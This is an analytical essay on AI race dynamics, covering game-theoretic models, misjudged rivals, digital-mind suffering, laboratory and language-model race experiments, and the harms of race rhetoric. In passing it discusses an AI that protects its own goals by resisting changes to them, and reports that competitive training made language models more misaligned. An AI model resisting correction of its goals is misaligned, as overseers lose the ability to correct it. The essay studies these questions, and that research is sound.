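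*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams act as AI companies and as the US and Chinese governments. In the game, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Simulated elections that moved the US presidency from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted agreements with other countries. Most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so the difference between American and Chinese companies may partly reflect the players' assumptions about China.

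An agreement with an unreliable partner can still have value. In the repeated game, the chance that a new government will abandon a pact weakens it in the same way as the chance that the race will end, and patient states can sustain a pact even when either risk is substantial.

Leaders also misjudge their rivals. John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union (Institute for Global Affairs, *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, 2024). Belfield and Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that mistaken fears of this kind led the United States to rush to build military technologies it didn't necessarily need, though they accept that some crash programs were justified.

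States can also underestimate their rivals. The American strategist Wohlstetter (1974) called it a myth that the United States always overestimated the Soviet Union. By his account, the United States spent about three years expecting a missile gap, but it spent far longer underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead. Overestimating a rival then makes the race more dangerous, while underestimating one makes it safer, although the overconfident team loses. If the team's lead is 0.5 but it believes the lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent. If the lead is really 0.1 but the team believes it is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. A rival that knows the real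 lead can then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4, which makes the risk about 60 percent instead of 90.

Mistakes in both directions seem likely with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count planes and missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Two states could therefore enter a crisis with each expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

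A state may not be responding to its rival at all. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the best-informed studies of the Cold War found no close link between one superpower's buildup and the other's, and internal reasons for buying weapons deserve more attention. If AI programs also follow domestic budgets and politics, neither restraint nor acceleration by one country would change what the other does. That would undermine pacts that rely on the threat of renewed racing. A country that fears its rival's success would still be tempted to cut precautions, whether or not the rival responds to what it does.

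### Disagreement about the payoffs

Governments that disagree about the risk of extinction can at least look for better evidence. When the risk involves digital minds, they may also disagree about what would count as evidence and whether the outcome is bad.

Suppose three governments apply the RAND numbers to digital workers. All three expect a faster pace to create many more workers, most of them happy and some miserable. The first government counts a loss of 4 if the workers can suffer and puts the chance that they can at 50 percent, so its c is 2. It will hold back if its rival does, as in a Stag Hunt. The second counts the same loss but puts the chance at 10 percent, so its c is 0.4 and it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The third thinks the workers' happiness outweighs their misery and counts the faster pace as an extra benefit of 1. It prefers a race to mutual restraint, so its game is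 Deadlock.

Research on consciousness might lead the first two governments to agree, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement with the third over whether happiness can make up for suffering. DiGiovanni also describes a common view on which each additional miserable life is as bad as the last, while additional happy lives matter less and less. A government with this view could welcome a small digital workforce and oppose a large one with the same proportion of miserable workers. It could therefore move from one game to another as the technology spreads, even without new information or a change in values.

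An agreement on safeguards may hold under these conditions even though an agreement on pace is fragile. All three governments could accept a rule that placed little burden on them and ensured that no workers were miserable, without reducing the number of happy ones. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about moral uncertainty, which is that severe suffering is worth preventing under most moral views, even though those views differ on what is good. The second government would be the hardest to persuade if the rule were burdensome, because it doubts that the workers feel anything.

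### Races with several winners

Most race models end when someone builds the technology, so they leave out what happens afterward. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could soon erase any lead. In the game Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each team then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and a single failure led to a bad outcome for everyone.

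We can extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues to a case where two teams that know nothing about capabilities both deploy their AIs, and a failure of either AI is a disaster for both teams. If both AIs work, the first team to finish gets 1 and the other gets 1 − e. Let s be the probability that each AI works. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by ε/1.5. This raises its expected payoff by s²ε/1.5, because the team gets the prize only if both AIs work. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by sε/2, because its own AI is more likely to fail and it would have finished first half the time.

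The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.75, the same safety level as in the original model. But avoiding disaster now requires both AIs to work, which happens only 56 percent of the time, so the risk rises from 25 to 44 percent.

If finishing second is worth half as much as finishing first, e falls to 0.5 and both teams take complete precautions. Having several winners therefore adds ways for things to go wrong but may also make winning less important, and the overall effect depends on how much a late finisher can still gain. Replying to a commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author points out a related result. If a loser's AI can also cause doom and the risk is high enough, each side does best to hold back whatever the other does, because joining the race would only add a second chance of disaster.

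The change is larger when the harm falls on outsiders. In the earlier variant, a team's precautions protected outsiders only if it won. If both teams deploy, and each would cause the full harm H without precautions, a team's precautions matter whether or not it wins. Both teams then take complete precautions once wH is above 0.67 instead of 1.33. If they take none, outsiders suffer twice as much as they would with a single winner. This version seems closer to how digital labor would spread, since companies would probably keep selling it long after the first one succeeded.

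### Tiny probabilities and enormous harms

Suppose each team in the original variant counts a millionth of outsiders' suffering as its own loss, and some scenario would cause a trillion units of suffering with probability p. The product wH is then a million times p. An analyst who puts p at 1 in 100,000 gets 10, well above the threshold of 1.33, and predicts complete precautions, while one who puts it at 1 in 10 million gets 0.1 and predicts none. We have no data for choosing between these estimates, so the prediction depends on the analyst's guess.

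Real leaders may not do this multiplication. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would mean treating p as zero. Players who did this would act as if they didn't care about outsiders, even if they sincerely did.

People trying to reduce suffering risks also face a problem that philosophers call cluelessness. An action has countless long-run effects, and the unforeseeable ones may outweigh the intended one. For example, a treaty that protected digital minds for a decade might also cause a backlash that left them worse off for a century. If nobody can tell which effect would be larger, expected value can't guide the decision, because even its sign is unknown.

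DiGiovanni's main reply relies on persistent states, conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them. Suppose a good effect has a 1 percent chance of disappearing each year. It has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If an action instead helps the world enter a better persistent state, its effect lasts, and a forecaster has to predict only what happens before that state begins. One possible example is a world dominated by an AI that protects its own goals. Such an AI would use its current goals to judge any proposed change to them, so it would usually resist the change.

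DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are more prone to vast suffering, or to stop the world from drifting into a bad one later. The reply is therefore strongest for actions that affect which goals the first dominant AI has. It is weaker for a measure such as Saad's tie-breaking rule, whose benefits would depend on many later decisions by people who might drop it.

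Another approach is to leave the problem to future people, who will know more, and help them now by promoting a norm against risking immense suffering. This requires less foresight, but someone still has to judge whether a norm will help or backfire.

### Tests of race models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the most direct laboratory test. The researchers recruited people online, paired them and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

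Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that players become careful once an outcome is bad enough for them. With its standard settings, the researchers' evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 98 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 2 percent of the time at 90 percent. Its predictions resemble the data only with settings that make players much less responsive to payoffs, which the researchers chose because they fit best. The researchers also expected each person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it didn't.

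The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When a player had been safe and the race was level, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe by about 1.8 or 1.9. This supports models in which restraint depends on what the other side does. The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker, since the result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both need a new experiment to confirm them.

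*Humans Are More Diverse* reports results from seven language models playing the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Small changes in the instructions could reverse how a model's choices depended on its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When the researchers told it that it was playing an executive with a taste for risk, it did so more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent).

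A plausible sequence of moves also doesn't show that a model understands the game. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 test questions. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. The seven models that played the game did not include this one and may have done better. Even so, a simulated race between language models is poor evidence of what governments would do, though it is better evidence about races in which companies let AI systems make the decisions.

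*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tests a related idea by training language models to win over audiences in competition with each other. In 9 out of 10 cases, this made them more misaligned. Players in a race model keep the same values throughout, but here the pressure to win changed the language models. If competition changes people and companies too, a firm that entered a race with some concern for digital minds might lose it. This is a conjecture, and the paper notes that simulations with language models can misrepresent how people behave.

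Role-play allows politics and bargaining that laboratory games leave out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it. Facilitators almost always offered the winning team a chance to delay deployment for safety, but no team took it. Real companies, by contrast, paused some of their work in 2026.

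The role-play results are hard to separate from the game's design. The facilitators helped write the rules, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and unsurprisingly, governments usually fell behind. A team also has little to lose by deploying in the last turn, because the game is about to end.

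No known experiment or role-play directly tests a race model on suffering risks. In the laboratory race, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, which the researchers list as a limitation. A simple extension would make each unsafe choice take money from a third person who has no move in the game. Researchers could then vary the size of the loss and see whether players' concern grows in proportion to it or levels off. This would measure concern for another human, which might be a poor guide to concern for a digital mind.

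### Harm done by race models

A model of a race can influence the people it describes. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from those of talking as if there is one. Either the race or the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely.

In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies use the race as an argument against regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, American efforts to win a race could prompt China to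 start racing.

The effect of such talk depends on the game. In the first Stag Hunt above, each state should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely to wait than to deploy. A speech that lowers this probability from 60 to 40 percent would start a race, even though the payoffs are the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the speech would make no difference, because both states would deploy anyway. Calling a Stag Hunt a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore an especially harmful mistake, since it can destroy the trust that would have prevented the race. But saying nothing is also dangerous if a rival really is racing, so researchers should say how strong the evidence is and which game they think it supports.

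Research on threats might also teach people or AI systems how to make them. In the earlier threat game, threateners carried out threats in 12 percent of cases. If publication raised the share of threateners who could commit to their threats from 30 to 40 percent, that figure would rise to 16 percent. If it also raised the share of targets that refuse from 40 to 60 percent, the figure would be 24 percent. The figure would fall only if so many targets refused that threats were no longer worth making.

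There is no evidence on which of these effects is largest. The idea of winning by committing first is decades old, so explaining it again probably adds little danger. Defenses such as surrogate goals work only if potential threateners know about them, which is a good reason to publish them. There is much less reason to publish a detailed account of which kinds of suffering would put the most pressure on a particular target, since it would help a threatener more than anyone else.

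### The case for simple models

Modelers know that their races are unrealistic. *Humans Are More Diverse* defends the idealized game by saying that "its value is control": researchers can change one feature, such as a player's position, and see what happens while everything else stays the same, which nobody can do with a real race between the United States and China. People who build a simple model also have to state their assumptions, so others can find the one they disagree with. The dispute over whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma became clearer once both sides had written down their payoffs.

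The models can still help identify what matters. Before them, it was not obvious that some safety research could make a race more dangerous while other safety research makes restraint easier. A policymaker can use this distinction without believing any of the numbers. The conclusion that players ignore any harm to which they give no weight is more robust, because it follows from the definition of a payoff. It would hold even if the race had several winners or the players misjudged each other.

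The defense is weaker when models disagree about the direction of an effect. Openness increases danger in some models and makes restraint possible in others, and helping a laggard can raise or lower the risk. Choosing between them requires knowing which one resembles the real race, and the experiments so far are too small and artificial to settle that. The evidence is even weaker for suffering risks, because the most important parameter is how much weight players give to outsiders, and what we know about that comes from cases involving hens and enslaved people rather than digital minds.
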